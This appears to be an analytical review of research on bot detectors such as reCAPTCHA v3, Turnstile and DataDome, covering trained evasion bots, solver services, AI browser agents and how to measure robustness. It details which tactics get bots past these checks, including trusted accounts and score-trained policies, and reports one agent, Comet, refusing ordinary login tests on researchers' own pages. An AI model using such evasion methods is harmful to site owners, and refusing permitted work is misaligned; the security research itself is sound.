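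It is also unclear whether the researchers used the live score to train the program at all. They describe reCAPTCHA's score as the reward in one passage, but in another they write that they trained the policy on a grid and then applied it in the reCAPTCHA environment. If they trained it in a simulation that rewarded the program for reaching the button, reCAPTCHA scored the program only after training. The experiment would then show that a program with a simple learned route can score 0.9, but it would be no evidence that scores help anyone to train a bot.

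Some press coverage in 2019 objected that the program had beaten a secondary check, the "I'm not a robot" box, and not the invisible score. There is some evidence for this in the paper, which describes the mouse moving to a checkbox, a feature of reCAPTCHA v2. But the results are scores such as 0.3 and 0.9, which v2 doesn't give its clients, so the box may just have been the button that triggered the assessment. Even if the critics were right, the result would still have some relevance to v3, since *Robot Visions* (2026) describes both versions as running on a shared risk-analysis system. This objection is less serious than the missing baseline.

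Akrout and colleagues also ran their test on only one page, so v3 could not detect a pattern across pages. They left a test on several pages for later.

### A detector whose state is hidden

*Captcha me if you can* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues, 2022) reports a much stronger experiment, with an untrained baseline and sites that had real visitors. *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI* (Stanislowski), a student review from the University of Minnesota Morris, describes its design and results.

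In the 2019 formulation, the state was the position of the mouse, which the program could always observe. The score depends on much more, including the detector's measurements and its records of earlier visits, none of which the program can observe. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for doing so. In the partially observable kind, the program observes only clues to the state, here the score, and chooses actions using a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in.

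For example, suppose the detector either trusts a browser or suspects it. A trusted browser scores 0.7 or more on 80% of its visits and a suspected one on 20%. A program that starts out undecided and then sees a score of 0.7 can update its belief that the detector trusts it by Bayes' rule:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second such score raises the belief to 0.94, and a low one would bring it back down. The best action may differ between the two states, so a program that keeps track of them can do better than one that treats every visit alike. Keeping a hidden state also helps with a detector that builds up a reputation for each visitor. When a bot's earlier visits lower its score, the hidden state lets the program attribute the drop to that record instead of to its latest mouse movement.

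The score was an imperfect training signal. It took only four values, and according to Stanislowski it probably included deliberate random variation, because earlier researchers had found signs of this when they decoded the reCAPTCHA v2 script. The decoded script also gave the 2022 group some idea of which data Google collects, but not of how v3 weighs them, so the program had to learn from the scores alone.

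### Three programs on three sites

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built three programs of increasing ability. Piecewise could only move the mouse towards its target in straight segments. Bezier could move it in curves and choose its delays. Abstract could also type and scroll. They trained each of the last two on one site and then tested it on a busier one.

| Site | Traffic | What the researchers saw | Programs |
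|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | Set up for the experiment | Scores | Piecewise (training and test), Bezier (training) |
| A medium-sized site | Hundreds of requests a day | Scores, shared by the owner | Bezier (test), Abstract (training) |
| A large site | Thousands of requests a day | Only whether the site blocked a request | Abstract (test) |

This order is practical because early mistakes have no consequences on one's own site, and the medium-sized site had both real traffic and readable scores.

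Abstract's average score on the medium-sized site rose from about 0.45 to about 0.65 as it trained. Bezier, which had stopped learning by then, scored well at first, but its scores later fell. Stanislowski attributes the decline to repetitive inputs that reCAPTCHA came to recognise, although the graph alone can't rule out other causes. If that explanation is right, a bot that is trained only once may stop working.

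The gain of 0.20 somewhat overstates the benefit of training. A simple program that did not learn averaged more than 0.5 on the same site. Abstract began below this baseline, presumably because it was still experimenting, and finished less than 0.15 above it.

Stanislowski infers from the baseline's average score that even a naive bot can get past the default threshold. It can some of the time, but the average is weak evidence of how often. If half the visits score 0.3 and half score 0.7, the average is 0.5 and half the visits fail.

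### What training added and what trust had already supplied

On the large site the researchers could no longer read the scores, so they counted how often the site let a program through. They separated sessions that began with high trust, thanks to identity signals such as the browser and its cookies, from sessions that began with low trust. (The review assigns these results to the researchers' own site in one place, but Stanislowski's slides make clear that they come from the large one, where the owner had, according to the slides, given permission.)

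| Session began with | Program | Evasion rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Untrained baseline | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| High trust | Abstract, trained | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Low trust | Untrained baseline | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Low trust | Abstract, trained | 70.1% | 29.9% |

The 99.6% in the table is misleading when quoted alone, because the untrained program already got through 84.3% of the time in the same sessions. Training added 15.3 percentage points there, compared with 49.3 points in low-trust sessions.

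Training reduced the detection rate by a larger proportion in high-trust sessions than in low-trust ones. Out of 1,000 high-trust visits, the site would have stopped 157 by the untrained program and 4 by the trained one, a reduction of 97%. Out of 1,000 low-trust visits, it would have stopped 792 and 299, a reduction of 62%. The increase in the number of bots getting through is larger in low-trust sessions, but the high-trust result is worse for a client that relies on catching a few well-equipped bots, because it would now catch almost none. The review does not give the number of sessions, and the rate of 4 in 1,000 may be based on very few blocked visits, so the 97% is less certain than it looks.

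The untrained program also evaded detection more often in high-trust sessions (84.3%) than the trained program did in low-trust sessions (70.1%). The evasion rate rises by 78.8 points from the worst combination in the table to the best. If training is added first, it raises the rate by 49.3 points, and trust adds the remaining 29.5. If trust is added first, it raises the rate by 63.5 points, and training adds only 15.3. There is no single correct way to divide the gain between them, because each adds less when the other is already present.

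All four rates depend on the threshold that the site's owner set. But both programs faced the same threshold, so a lenient one alone can't explain the difference between their rates.

### From readable scores to unreadable ones

The program in "Abstract" learned on a site where the researchers could read scores, then worked on one where they could not. This transfer makes the private test site described earlier much more useful to an attacker. Keeping the target's scores secret, and even hiding the reason for a block, takes away nothing the attacker needs, because the program has already been trained.

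The policy transfers from one site to the other because both use the same detector. If reCAPTCHA rates curved, unevenly timed mouse movements as human on one site, it probably does so on another. The policy also controls only the bot's behaviour, so it does not depend much on what the site sells or who visits it.

The policy does not carry over cookies or account history, and Ousat and colleagues describe reCAPTCHA v3 as relying on historical telemetry and reputation to assess risk. This is consistent with the large site still stopping the trained program in 29.9% of low-trust sessions. The policy may also become less effective over time. Abstract could not stay active for long, because reCAPTCHA lowers the scores of visitors who send frequent or repetitive requests. Google closed the researchers' report as intended behaviour, but has kept changing the detector since 2022. *Adversarial Markov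 Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) later studied this kind of contest more generally and found that both defences and attacks can improve by learning from the interaction.

Stanislowski concludes that the score is largely to blame for the vulnerability, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a program can learn from the score well enough to evade the detector on another site. The researchers compared a trained program with an untrained one. To find out how much the score itself contributed, they would have had to train a second copy of Abstract on verdicts alone and compare the two copies.

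A copy of the program trained on verdicts instead of scores might have done fairly well. Even in low-trust sessions on the large site, the untrained program passed about one time in five, so the copy would have received some rewards from the start. But it would have learned more slowly. To distinguish reliably between a behaviour that passes 20% of the time and one that passes 30%, an attacker needs about 300 visits with each. At 20 seconds a visit, one comparison takes more than three hours, and training a policy requires a great many comparisons.

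An attacker can imitate a person without either kind of feedback. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) produced human-like typing and mouse movements by learning from recordings of people. They found that this evaded all their tests only when combined with changes to the browser.

### Turnstile, which returns only a verdict

If skill carries over from one reCAPTCHA site to another, it may also carry over to a different vendor's detector. Maxime Sateur, Javier Martínez Llamas, Davy Preuveneers and Wouter Joosen examined Turnstile in *Evaluating Turnstile as a Privacy-Conscious Alternative to reCAPTCHA* (2025). Preuveneers and Joosen had also worked on the 2022 experiment. Stanislowski cites the 2025 study as showing that a model trained to get past reCAPTCHA v3 can be used against other tools that measure similar things.

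Training a bot from scratch against Turnstile is slow because Turnstile returns only a verdict, not a risk score. But an attacker could first train the bot on a competitor's product that reveals a score, and the bot would then only need to pass Turnstile. Cloudflare's decision to withhold the score would therefore protect Turnstile less than it seems to.

How far the result supports this depends on why the bot passed. Turnstile checks somewhat different things from reCAPTCHA. Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues explain in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA* that it examines session data, such as request headers and browser characteristics, and does not use cookies. Ousat and colleagues likewise describe its background checks as tests of the browser environment. A bot in a convincing browser might therefore pass regardless of how it moved the mouse.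 The 2019 experiment has the same problem, and the solution is the same. An untrained program has to visit Turnstile in the same browser, because only the difference between the two programs' pass rates can be credited to the training. Stanislowski reports neither rate.

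## Whether the score measures behaviour or identity

A visitor might score 0.9 on reCAPTCHA v3 by acting like a person, or by arriving in a browser that Google has good reason to trust. The two explanations predict different scores for some simple visits:

| Visit | If behaviour decides the score | If identity decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| A clumsy bot in a browser with a long, ordinary history | Low | High |
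| A bot that moves and types like a person, in a new browser | High | Low |
| A person in a new browser | High | Low |

If the score depends on behaviour, an attacker has to train a bot to act convincingly human and can use the score as feedback at every step. When it depends on identity instead, the attacker mainly needs a trusted browser and can use the score to check that the browser is good enough, which takes a few visits rather than the thousands needed for training.

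The answer also matters to people who use the score for measurement. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that fill in online surveys, counts an agent as detected if it scores 0.5 or less. If the score mostly reflects identity, this test partly measures which browser the agent ran in, and the same agent might pass in its owner's everyday browser.

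### Buying tokens from solver services

Solver services pass bot checks for paying customers, using software, hired people or both. Ousat and colleagues set up their own login pages and gave seven such services 100 tasks for each kind of check the service supported. They then sent the returned tokens to the bot-check vendors for verification.

All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 in every trial, and the six that offered Turnstile always passed it. Only two services handled hCaptcha. Both always passed its easy puzzles, but one passed only 58% of the hard ones. Against reCAPTCHA v3, three services never got a score above 0.5. The other four succeeded in 26%, 30%, 41% and 63% of trials, for an average of 23% across all seven.

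A service can have somebody else solve a v2 puzzle, but v3 has no puzzle, and Google scores the browser that requested the token. Ousat and colleagues suggest that the services' tokens fail because they carry little of the history on which the score depends. The timing is loosely consistent with this. The three services that always failed returned their tokens in 2 to 18 seconds, while the most successful one took about 40, possibly because it was running a real browser. But the researchers could not see how any service worked. The services may use browsers with a history that Google has learned to distrust because they produce thousands of tokens. That would still be an effect of identity, but it would suggest that a trusted identity can lose that trust through heavy use.

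The 23% average understates what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can choose the best service. Prices in the sample ranged from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 tokens. Even if the best service charged the top price, 1,000 tokens that passed v3 would cost about $8. The detector makes the attack more expensive, but not enough to deter anyone who expects to earn more than a cent per visit.

### Four agents in four browsers

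A browser agent controls the browser that Google scores, so it may be able to supply the history that a bought token lacks. Ousat and colleagues first tried six agent products with their default settings, 20 times on each page. The only one that consistently passed v3 was an extension that runs inside the user's own Chrome, signed in to a Google account. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, refused on policy grounds to fill in or submit the login forms in every trial, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. This policy restricts only Comet's users, and here it also blocked researchers who were testing their own pages.

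To find out what made the extension different, Ousat and colleagues took four agents whose browser they could replace and ran each one in four conditions:

- the automated browser that comes with the agent
- ordinary Chrome in a private window
- ordinary Chrome with a new profile, signed in to a newly created Google account
- ordinary Chrome with an established Google account and the cookies and browsing history of normal use

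Each agent made 20 attempts in each condition on each of three pages. The table shows how many of the four agents got through.

| Browser | reCAPTCHA v3 | Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | Invisible Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chrome, private window | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chrome, new account | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chrome, established account | 4 | 2 | 3 |

v3 scored the agents 0.1 on their 240 visits without an established account. With the established account, each agent passed 18 to 20 of its 20 attempts, scoring from 0.7 to 1.0. The failures came from agents that did not finish the login. The four agents type and click quite differently, but this did not affect whether they passed.

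Changing the language model made no difference to the score either. Ousat and colleagues ran two of the agents with four models each in the trusted browser, 100 times per combination. More capable models completed more logins, with completion rates ranging from 55% to 99%, but all 710 completed logins scored 0.9 or 1.0.

These results clearly favour identity, but the established account differed from the new one in age, cookies, browsing history and use of Google's services all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these Google rewards. Ousat and colleagues also report no scores for people, which leaves it unclear whether v3 detected the agents as bots. If a person in a private window would have scored 0.7, v3 did detect them and the account's history outweighed the evidence, but if the person would also have scored 0.1, v3 may not have detected them.

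Turnstile responded to other properties. Three agents passed it in ordinary Chrome without a Google account, and one of those passed even in its own automated browser. The fourth failed everywhere, including in the browser that v3 rated low-risk. Ousat and colleagues attribute the difference to how each agent produces its input, since the agent that always failed can click a button without first moving the pointer to it. Three of the four agents passed with no training on reCAPTCHA, which also weakens the 2025 study's evidence that such training carries over to Turnstile.

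The v2 results are harder to interpret. Ousat and colleagues write in one passage that v2, like v3, does not take into account how an agent types and clicks. Yet two of their four agents failed v2 even with the established account. All four used the same browser and account, so the difference must lie in the agents, and the two that failed imitate typing least completely. Behaviour may also affect v3 scores without changing how many agents pass. An agent that scored 0.7 and one that scored 1.0 both cleared the threshold, and Ousat and colleagues do not break the scores down by agent. If v2 has a stricter threshold for skipping the puzzle, the same difference could determine whether an agent passes.

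### Why behaviour mattered in other experiments

In the 2022 experiment by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, training a program's behaviour more than tripled its evasion rate in low-trust sessions. The reCAPTCHA v3 score must therefore depend at least partly on behaviour, since the training could not have helped if the score were based only on identity.

Tests of v2 have also found an effect of behaviour. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, counted how many picture puzzles a bot had to solve before v2 let it through:

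| Bot | Median puzzles | Mean puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No mouse movement | 13 | 19.2 |
| Mouse moves in straight lines | 7 | 9.7 |
| Mouse moves in curves | 5 | 8.4 |
| Curves, plus a real user's cookies and history | 2 | 2.7 |

Moving the mouse roughly halved the number of puzzles, and curves did not do significantly better than straight lines. Adding a real person's cookies and history then cut the mean by another two thirds. Plesner and colleagues also included a human control, which Ousat and colleagues lack, although with only one person. Using the same automated browser, cookies and history as the bot, that person had to solve 3.5 puzzles on average. The bot's average of 2.7 was not significantly different, so v2 apparently did not distinguish a person from a bot when identity was held constant.

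An older experiment, *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016), found no effect of behaviour. It tried erratic mouse movements, repeated clicks and clicks without any movement, and none of them made a bot less likely to pass v2. The result depended on a Google tracking cookie. Once the cookie was nine days old, v2 waived the puzzle, even if the browser had visited nothing in the meantime. Google changed the system after the researchers reported this.

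These findings can all be true, because Google keeps changing the detector and because the experiments started from different levels of trust. Stanislowski, drawing on earlier research, describes behaviour as having less influence when a visitor's identity already looks good. It may also have little influence when the identity looks bad enough. Take the invented detector from earlier, with typing x₁, mouse movement x₂ and history x₃, and suppose the vendor decides to rely more on history:

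z = 2x₁ + x₂ + 8x₃ − 6

| History | Score with the least human behaviour | Score with the most human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Behaviour decides the outcome only when the client has a partial history. A client with no history fails even if it behaves perfectly, and even the clumsiest bot passes if it has a full history. A researcher who tested only these two extremes would conclude that the detector ignores behaviour, while one who tested only partial histories would think behaviour is decisive.

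Ousat and colleagues may have tested the extremes and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues the middle. In the 2022 low-trust sessions, an untrained program got through about one time in five. At that rate, Ousat and colleagues' 240 visits would have produced about 50 passes, but they saw none. Their agents therefore faced a stricter detector than the 2022 program did, or started with less trust. The agents also had no training in imitating people, so the experiment compared four machine-like ways of using a page. Running a program trained like the 2022 one in all four of the 2026 browser conditions could settle the question.

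### The argument from accessible trust signals

Ousat and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind have a weakness that better classification can't repair. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A check that demands nothing of visitors has to trust signals that ordinary people already have.
2. Attackers can acquire those signals too.
3. Once an attacker has them, they work again and again.
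4. Therefore the cost that the detector adds to each attempt falls towards zero.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. If a site accepted only signals that few people have, it would block everyone else. But a signal can be common without being easy to copy. Many ordinary phones can produce an attestation, a cryptographic statement that the device is genuine. Ousat and colleagues themselves recommend tying trust to a device this way.

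The experiment is weaker evidence for the second premise than it appears, because the researchers already had an established account. They did not buy one or build one up from scratch, so they report no price. The new account they created did not work, and how long it would have taken to mature is unknown. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that v2 did not waive the puzzle for new Google accounts until 60 days had passed, even if the accounts were phone-verified. But they could create more than 63,000 tracking cookies a day from a single computer, and each would have become useful after nine days. A waiting period delays an attack but is a small obstacle if the attacker can prepare many identities at once.

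The conclusion depends most on the third premise. If an identity costs A to acquire and survives N attempts before Google stops trusting it, then

cost per attempt = running cost + A / N

The running cost covers the agent's computing time and the language model. A login took the agents one to three and a half minutes on average, so this cost is not trivial, but the attacker would pay it on an unprotected page too. The detector adds only A / N, the cost of the account divided by the number of attempts it survives. If an established account cost $10 (an invented figure), the detector would add 10 cents per attempt for an account that survived 100 attempts, and a hundredth of a cent for one that survived 100,000.

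The best evidence on N, the number of logins an account can be used for, is the 710 completed logins, assuming that they all used one account, as the paper implies. At $10 per account, that would be 1.4 cents per login, which is still more than the 0.8 cents for a passing token from the best solver service at the top price. The study therefore shows that an account can be used for hundreds of logins to the researchers' own test pages. But all 800 attempts took about 27 hours of running time, far less than a campaign that tries millions of stolen passwords. The study did not test one account at the volume of real abuse, so N could be a thousand or a million.

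Other experiments suggest that heavy reuse has a limit. The program trained in 2022 could not stay active for long before its scores fell. Plesner and colleagues ran a bot repeatedly from one network address, and v2 treated it normally for about 20 runs. It then set more and more puzzles, and the researchers gave up after nearly 200 in a single run. When they changed the address between runs, the bot completed all 100 runs. Sivakorn and colleagues found that v2 waived the puzzle at most eight times a day for each cookie. They still collected between 52,000 and 59,000 passes a day by using many cookies. At eight passes each, 55,000 passes require about 6,900 cookies.

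Under a daily limit, an attack thus costs as much as the identities it requires. Accounts that need months of plausible use are a better barrier than cookies, which anyone can create in a second, especially since Google sees the same account on every site that uses reCAPTCHA and can notice when it logs in a thousand times a day. An attacker who only wants to buy 20 concert tickets or fill in 50 surveys can probably do so with one account without reaching the limit, so the detector adds almost nothing to the cost of each attempt. It has not been shown that the same is true of mass abuse.

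Ousat and colleagues add that clients can't solve the problem by raising the threshold, because the agents already score as high as real users. The agents scored 0.9 and 1.0, which leaves little room for a higher threshold. But the researchers measured no real users, so they can't say how many people a threshold of 0.9 would exclude.

### The puzzle behind the score

A client has to decide how to handle visitors who score 0.1. Liu suggested two-factor authentication or a phone check when v3 came out, but many sites show a picture puzzle instead, usually the one from v2. Bots without a trusted history then get the puzzle, which may be easier to solve than getting a high score.

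Suphannee Sivakorn, who also led the 2016 study, and Samantha Gottlieb tested this in *Robot Visions*. They ran an automated solver, built on two free image-recognition models, on an ordinary laptop in 500 live v2 sessions. Each session used a fresh browser with no Google account or browsing history, so Google always showed puzzles and a trusted identity could not inflate the result. The solver passed in 463 sessions (92.6%). The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

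On a labelled test set, one of the two models solved 58% of the puzzles made of separate photographs, and the other solved 43.5% of those that divide a single photograph into squares. The success rate per session is higher because v2 allows repeated attempts and, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, accepts some imperfect answers. If one correct answer is enough and attempts are independent, a model that solves 43.5% of puzzles has about a 94% chance of succeeding within five attempts.

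The paper explains the 37 failed sessions in two ways that do not fit together well. In one passage, Sivakorn and Gottlieb blame Google's continuing suspicion, which kept the puzzles coming until the solver reached the limit of 20. In another, they blame the divided photographs. The solver succeeded 99.5% of the time when a session contained only separate photographs, but 86% to 88% of the time when at least half of the puzzles were divided. If the second explanation is right, a better model would remove most of the failures. Claude Sonnet 5, working from written instructions, solved 95.5% of the separate-photograph puzzles in the test set but only 50.5% of the divided ones. It was also too slow for many live sessions, which expire after about two minutes.

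Suppose a site sends everyone who scores below 0.5 to this puzzle. In the tests by Ousat and colleagues, v3 stopped every agent that arrived without an established account. If those agents could solve puzzles as well as Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program, 92.6% of them would still get in, about a minute later. The site would be no harder to enter than one that used only the puzzle, and it would also admit bots with a trusted history without showing them a puzzle.

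This calculation combines two studies that used different bots, so the exact rate is uncertain. But the solver services also passed v2 in every trial, so the puzzle is a weak second check either way.

### Visitors without a history

A client that drops the puzzle and just blocks low scores avoids this problem but shuts out some real people. If the score mostly reflects identity, these will be people who browse in private windows, delete their cookies, hide their network address or have just opened an account. Stanislowski says such visitors start with a low score and have to prove themselves through their behaviour.

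Few direct measurements of this exist. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, the private window and the new account both scored 0.1, but an agent was controlling the browser. According to TechSpot, an investigation by the outlet Chuppl suggested that these checks are better at blocking people who anonymise their browser than at blocking bots, but TechSpot's report gives no rates. The 60-day wait for new accounts in 2016 is firmer evidence because it applied even to accounts with a verified phone number. However, it concerns v2, and Google has since changed the system.

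The best figures for real people come from *Dazed & Confused*, a study of students who met v2 while creating an account or recovering a password. They had to log in to the university's network first, so the researchers could be confident that they were human. About 20% failed the silent check and had to solve a picture puzzle. Those who passed took 1.85 seconds on average, and those who got the puzzle took 10.4 seconds. The study did not record who used privacy tools, so it cannot show whether those students failed more often.

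A low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop, 50 of them in private windows, and the detector blocks only those 50. The overall false-positive rate is 5%, which the shop may find acceptable, but the rate for people who browse privately is 100%. Someone the detector misjudges because of one odd mouse movement will probably pass on the next visit, but someone it misjudges for lack of history will fail again tomorrow, and on every other site that uses the same detector with a similar threshold.

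The alternatives also have drawbacks. A code sent to a phone requires the visitor's phone number, which someone who browses privately may not want to give. Picture puzzles exclude people who can't see them, and United Nations University describes the audio versions as heavily distorted.

Turnstile probably penalises private browsing less than v3 does, since it admitted three of the four agents from a private window with no Google account. But those three were bots that v3 had stopped.

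## What a test on a live detector can prove

Testers can show that a live detector is weak by getting a bot past it, which proves that evasion was possible for that bot, in that browser, on that site, on the day of the test. A failed attempt makes it more likely that the detector is strong but doesn't prove it, because another bot might have passed, or the same one after a small change.

### Defining robustness for a detector that changes

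For a detector whose vendor keeps retraining it, robustness is best defined as a low evasion rate against attackers who adapt, at a stated rate of wrongly blocked people and a stated cost to the attacker. In symbols, let

E(α, C) = the highest evasion rate that any attacker can reach by spending at most C per attempt, when the threshold blocks a share α of real people

The detector is robust if even the most effective attack rarely evades it. A tester can try only a few attacks, so the measured evasion rate is a lower limit on the most effective attack's rate. That rate can change whenever the vendor updates the model, so any estimate of it needs a date.

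Without α, the definition would be easy to satisfy, since a detector that blocks everyone has an evasion rate of zero. The cost matters because bot checks rarely make evasion impossible. Rijo describes the premise of CAPTCHAs as economic, in that the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. An attacker's cost per successful entry is the cost per attempt divided by the evasion rate. If a detector lets through 5% of attempts and each attempt costs 0.01 cents, an entry costs 0.2 cents. If another detector lets through 50% of attempts but each costs $5, an entry costs $10, so the second detector protects most sites far better despite its higher evasion rate.

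Most published tests measure only the evasion rate and use bots that do not adapt, although the programs that researchers trained in 2019 and 2022 did adapt.

### Two independent measurements

*Web Runner 2049*, published in 2020 by Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, was the first broad test of commercial detectors, covering 15 services. Only four let the researchers open an account without talking to a sales representative, so they installed those four on their own site. For the rest, they had to send bots to the sites of ten randomly chosen clients of each service. The bots ranged from simple scripts to real browsers controlled by software, including browsers that few people automate.

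More than 75% of the protected sites stopped the simplest bots. In the login tests, a bot entered the correct password for one of the researchers' own accounts from an unfamiliar browser and location, as a thief with a stolen password would. The most successful bot got in 82.5% of the time, and the least successful 40% to 60%. A customer who logs in from a new laptop on holiday looks much the same to a detector, and the researchers did not measure how often the services blocked such customers. The services may therefore have let the bots in through carelessness or to avoid blocking real customers.

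Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, tested bots that other people had built to evade detection. They bought traffic from 20 sellers who advertised it as realistic, and gave each seller a different secret address on the same test site. Any visit to one of those addresses therefore came from a known seller's bots. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, judged every visit. Over three months in 2023 the site received 507,080 visits. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures, but the results for the individual sellers confirm this order.)

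The secret addresses solve a problem that limited earlier work. Venugopalan and colleagues point to a study of 36 billion requests to commercial sites that relied on a vendor's own detector to identify bots, so it could not find the bots that the detector missed.

The researchers also built their own detector, which looks for contradictions among a browser's properties. Many of the supposed iPhones, for example, reported screen sizes that no iPhone has. Adding its rules raised DataDome's detection rate from 55.44% to 76.88% and BotD's from 47.07% to 70.86%. The rules worked almost as well on the fifth of the visits that the researchers had set aside. But those visits came from the same sellers, who had no reason yet to fix the contradictions. The improvement was therefore measured only against bots that had not adapted, and the researchers acknowledge that bots could evade some of the rules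 just by deleting their cookies.

### What counts as getting through

Evasion rates from different tests are often not comparable because the testers counted different things. Akrout and colleagues required a score of 0.9, Ousat and colleagues a score above 0.5, and Amin Azad and colleagues counted a bot as successful if the site did not block it. Suppose a bot makes 100 visits, of which 20 score 0.9, 30 score 0.7, 30 score 0.3 and 20 score 0.1. Its evasion rate could be any of these:

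| Criterion | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 | 20% |
| Score above 0.5 | 50% |
| Not blocked by a client with a threshold of 0.2 | 80% |
| Not blocked by a client that only records scores | 100% |

"Not blocked" is the loosest criterion because it tests the client site's choices along with the vendor's detector. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten test bots to each of 21,491 popular sites in 2026, and that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. This is useful information about websites, but it reveals little about detectors, since a site may have no detector or may not have set its detector to block anyone.

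A criterion can also favour the detector. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* is an undated comparison by Roundtable, which sells a detector called Proof of Human. It gave hCaptcha credit for every visit on which hCaptcha showed a puzzle, unless an AI agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, but an attacker would choose one that does not refuse. Most agents could easily solve the puzzles when they tried, so Roundtable calls hCaptcha's result an upper limit.

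### Where the test runs

Google warns its clients that results from a quiet test page may not match those from a busy site. Amin Azad and colleagues found large differences even between established sites that used the same service, with some blocking a bot that others let through. In one case, adding mouse movements and scrolling allowed a bot to load 1,000 pages on some sites, while others stopped it after about 60. Amin Azad and colleagues suspected that the sites' ordinary traffic differed, but they also considered misconfiguration and different attitudes to false positives. An outside tester cannot tell which explanation is correct.

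The tester's network may affect the result as much as the site does. On the researchers' own site, one detector let automated browsers load all 1,000 pages from a university network but stopped the same browsers after 7 to 24 pages when they connected from a rented cloud server. Two other services in the same test treated most bots about the same from both locations. A researcher who tested the first service only from campus would have concluded that it stopped almost nothing.

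### When the test runs

A detector's responses and the set of sites using it can change during an experiment. When Venugopalan and colleagues visited their own site with Brave, a browser that disguises some of its properties to protect privacy, DataDome started to flag the visits as bots only after about ten from each device. A tester who stopped at five visits would have recorded no errors. Amin Azad and colleagues took so long to write and run their tests that some sites dropped the detection service in the meantime, and they had to sample replacements.

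A live detector can also change after a test. Roundtable's *Proof of Human* used OpenAI's Operator agent to argue that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect AI agents in real browsers. In Roundtable's later comparison, ChatGPT's agent also got past v3. But in October 2026 Roundtable reported that v3 had caught 72% to 100% of the runs by three browser agents. Google may have retrained its detector on agents' traffic, but the agents and their browsers may also have been different.

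A tester can tell how much of a gain came from a better bot and how much from a changed detector by rerunning an unchanged bot in every test. Suppose a bot passes 60% of the time in March, and an improved version passes 80% of the time in June. If the old bot passes 75% of the time in June, 15 points of the gain came from a change in the detector and five from the improvement.

### How many trials are enough

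If a bot's true chance of passing is p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 evasion attempts succeeds, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the evasion rate is below 13.9%. At that rate, an attacker would get about 140 bots past the detector in every 1,000 attempts.

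| Trials without a success | Evasion rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A small sample is enough to detect a large difference between bots. If one bot passes all 20 trials and another passes none, luck is not a plausible explanation. But a small sample cannot reliably rule out rare successes, which matter most to an attacker with millions of stolen passwords. A bot that evades detection 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all 20 trials.

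The formula also assumes independent trials, but visits from the same browser or seller are not independent. Venugopalan and colleagues recorded half a million visits from only 20 sellers, and DataDome missed 2.6% of one seller's visits and 97% of another's. The average miss rate of 44.56% is precise for these sellers but could have been quite different for another 20. Like the average for the solver services, it also understates what an attacker can achieve. The seller with the 97% miss rate did equally well against BotD, though it sent only 382 visits.

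### Measuring errors on people

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. DataDome has advertised a false-positive rate of 0.01%. To confirm with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need about 30,000 visits by real people, with none misclassified as bots.

Visits from people are harder to collect than visits from bots, because the tester has to know that the visitors are human. Venugopalan and colleagues shared one of their secret addresses only with students at their university. Their rules wrongly flagged 3.16% of the 2,206 visits. They attribute these errors to students experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. They do not report how DataDome and BotD classified the same students' visits.

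Among visits with privacy browsers, DataDome flagged 41% of 300 with Brave and all of those with Tor, which hides a user's network address. BotD flagged none with either. The 41% is hard to reconcile with the statement that DataDome flagged everything after about ten visits per device, because with four devices that would be nearer 87%. Brave had about 1% of the browser market. If DataDome treated all Brave users this way, they alone would produce a false-positive rate of 0.41%, about 40 times the advertised rate for all users. The real rate is probably lower, because typical users don't visit one page over and over as these four machines did. BotD seems much less likely to flag real users in this test, but it also missed more of the purchased bots. Which detector is more robust depends on how bad a client considers each kind of error.

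Browser makers can measure the burden on a larger scale. Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection* reports that users solved a puzzle by hand in 40.5% of the reCAPTCHA v2 checks completed in Firefox and passed the other 59.5% without one. That puzzle rate is about twice the rate in the university study of v2 described earlier. But Mozilla's figure leaves out people who gave up, and it may include some bots running in Firefox. It measures how often v2 flags a Firefox browser as suspicious, which only approximates a false-positive rate.

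### Two vendor tests from autumn 2026

The October test by the makers of Proof of Human used 20 trials for each pairing of a bot and a detector. reCAPTCHA v3 caught most runs by the three browser agents but none by a disguised scripted bot. Turnstile caught none of the agents' runs. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The Turnstile result agrees fairly well with the browser-agent study, in which three of four agents passed Turnstile in ordinary Chrome.

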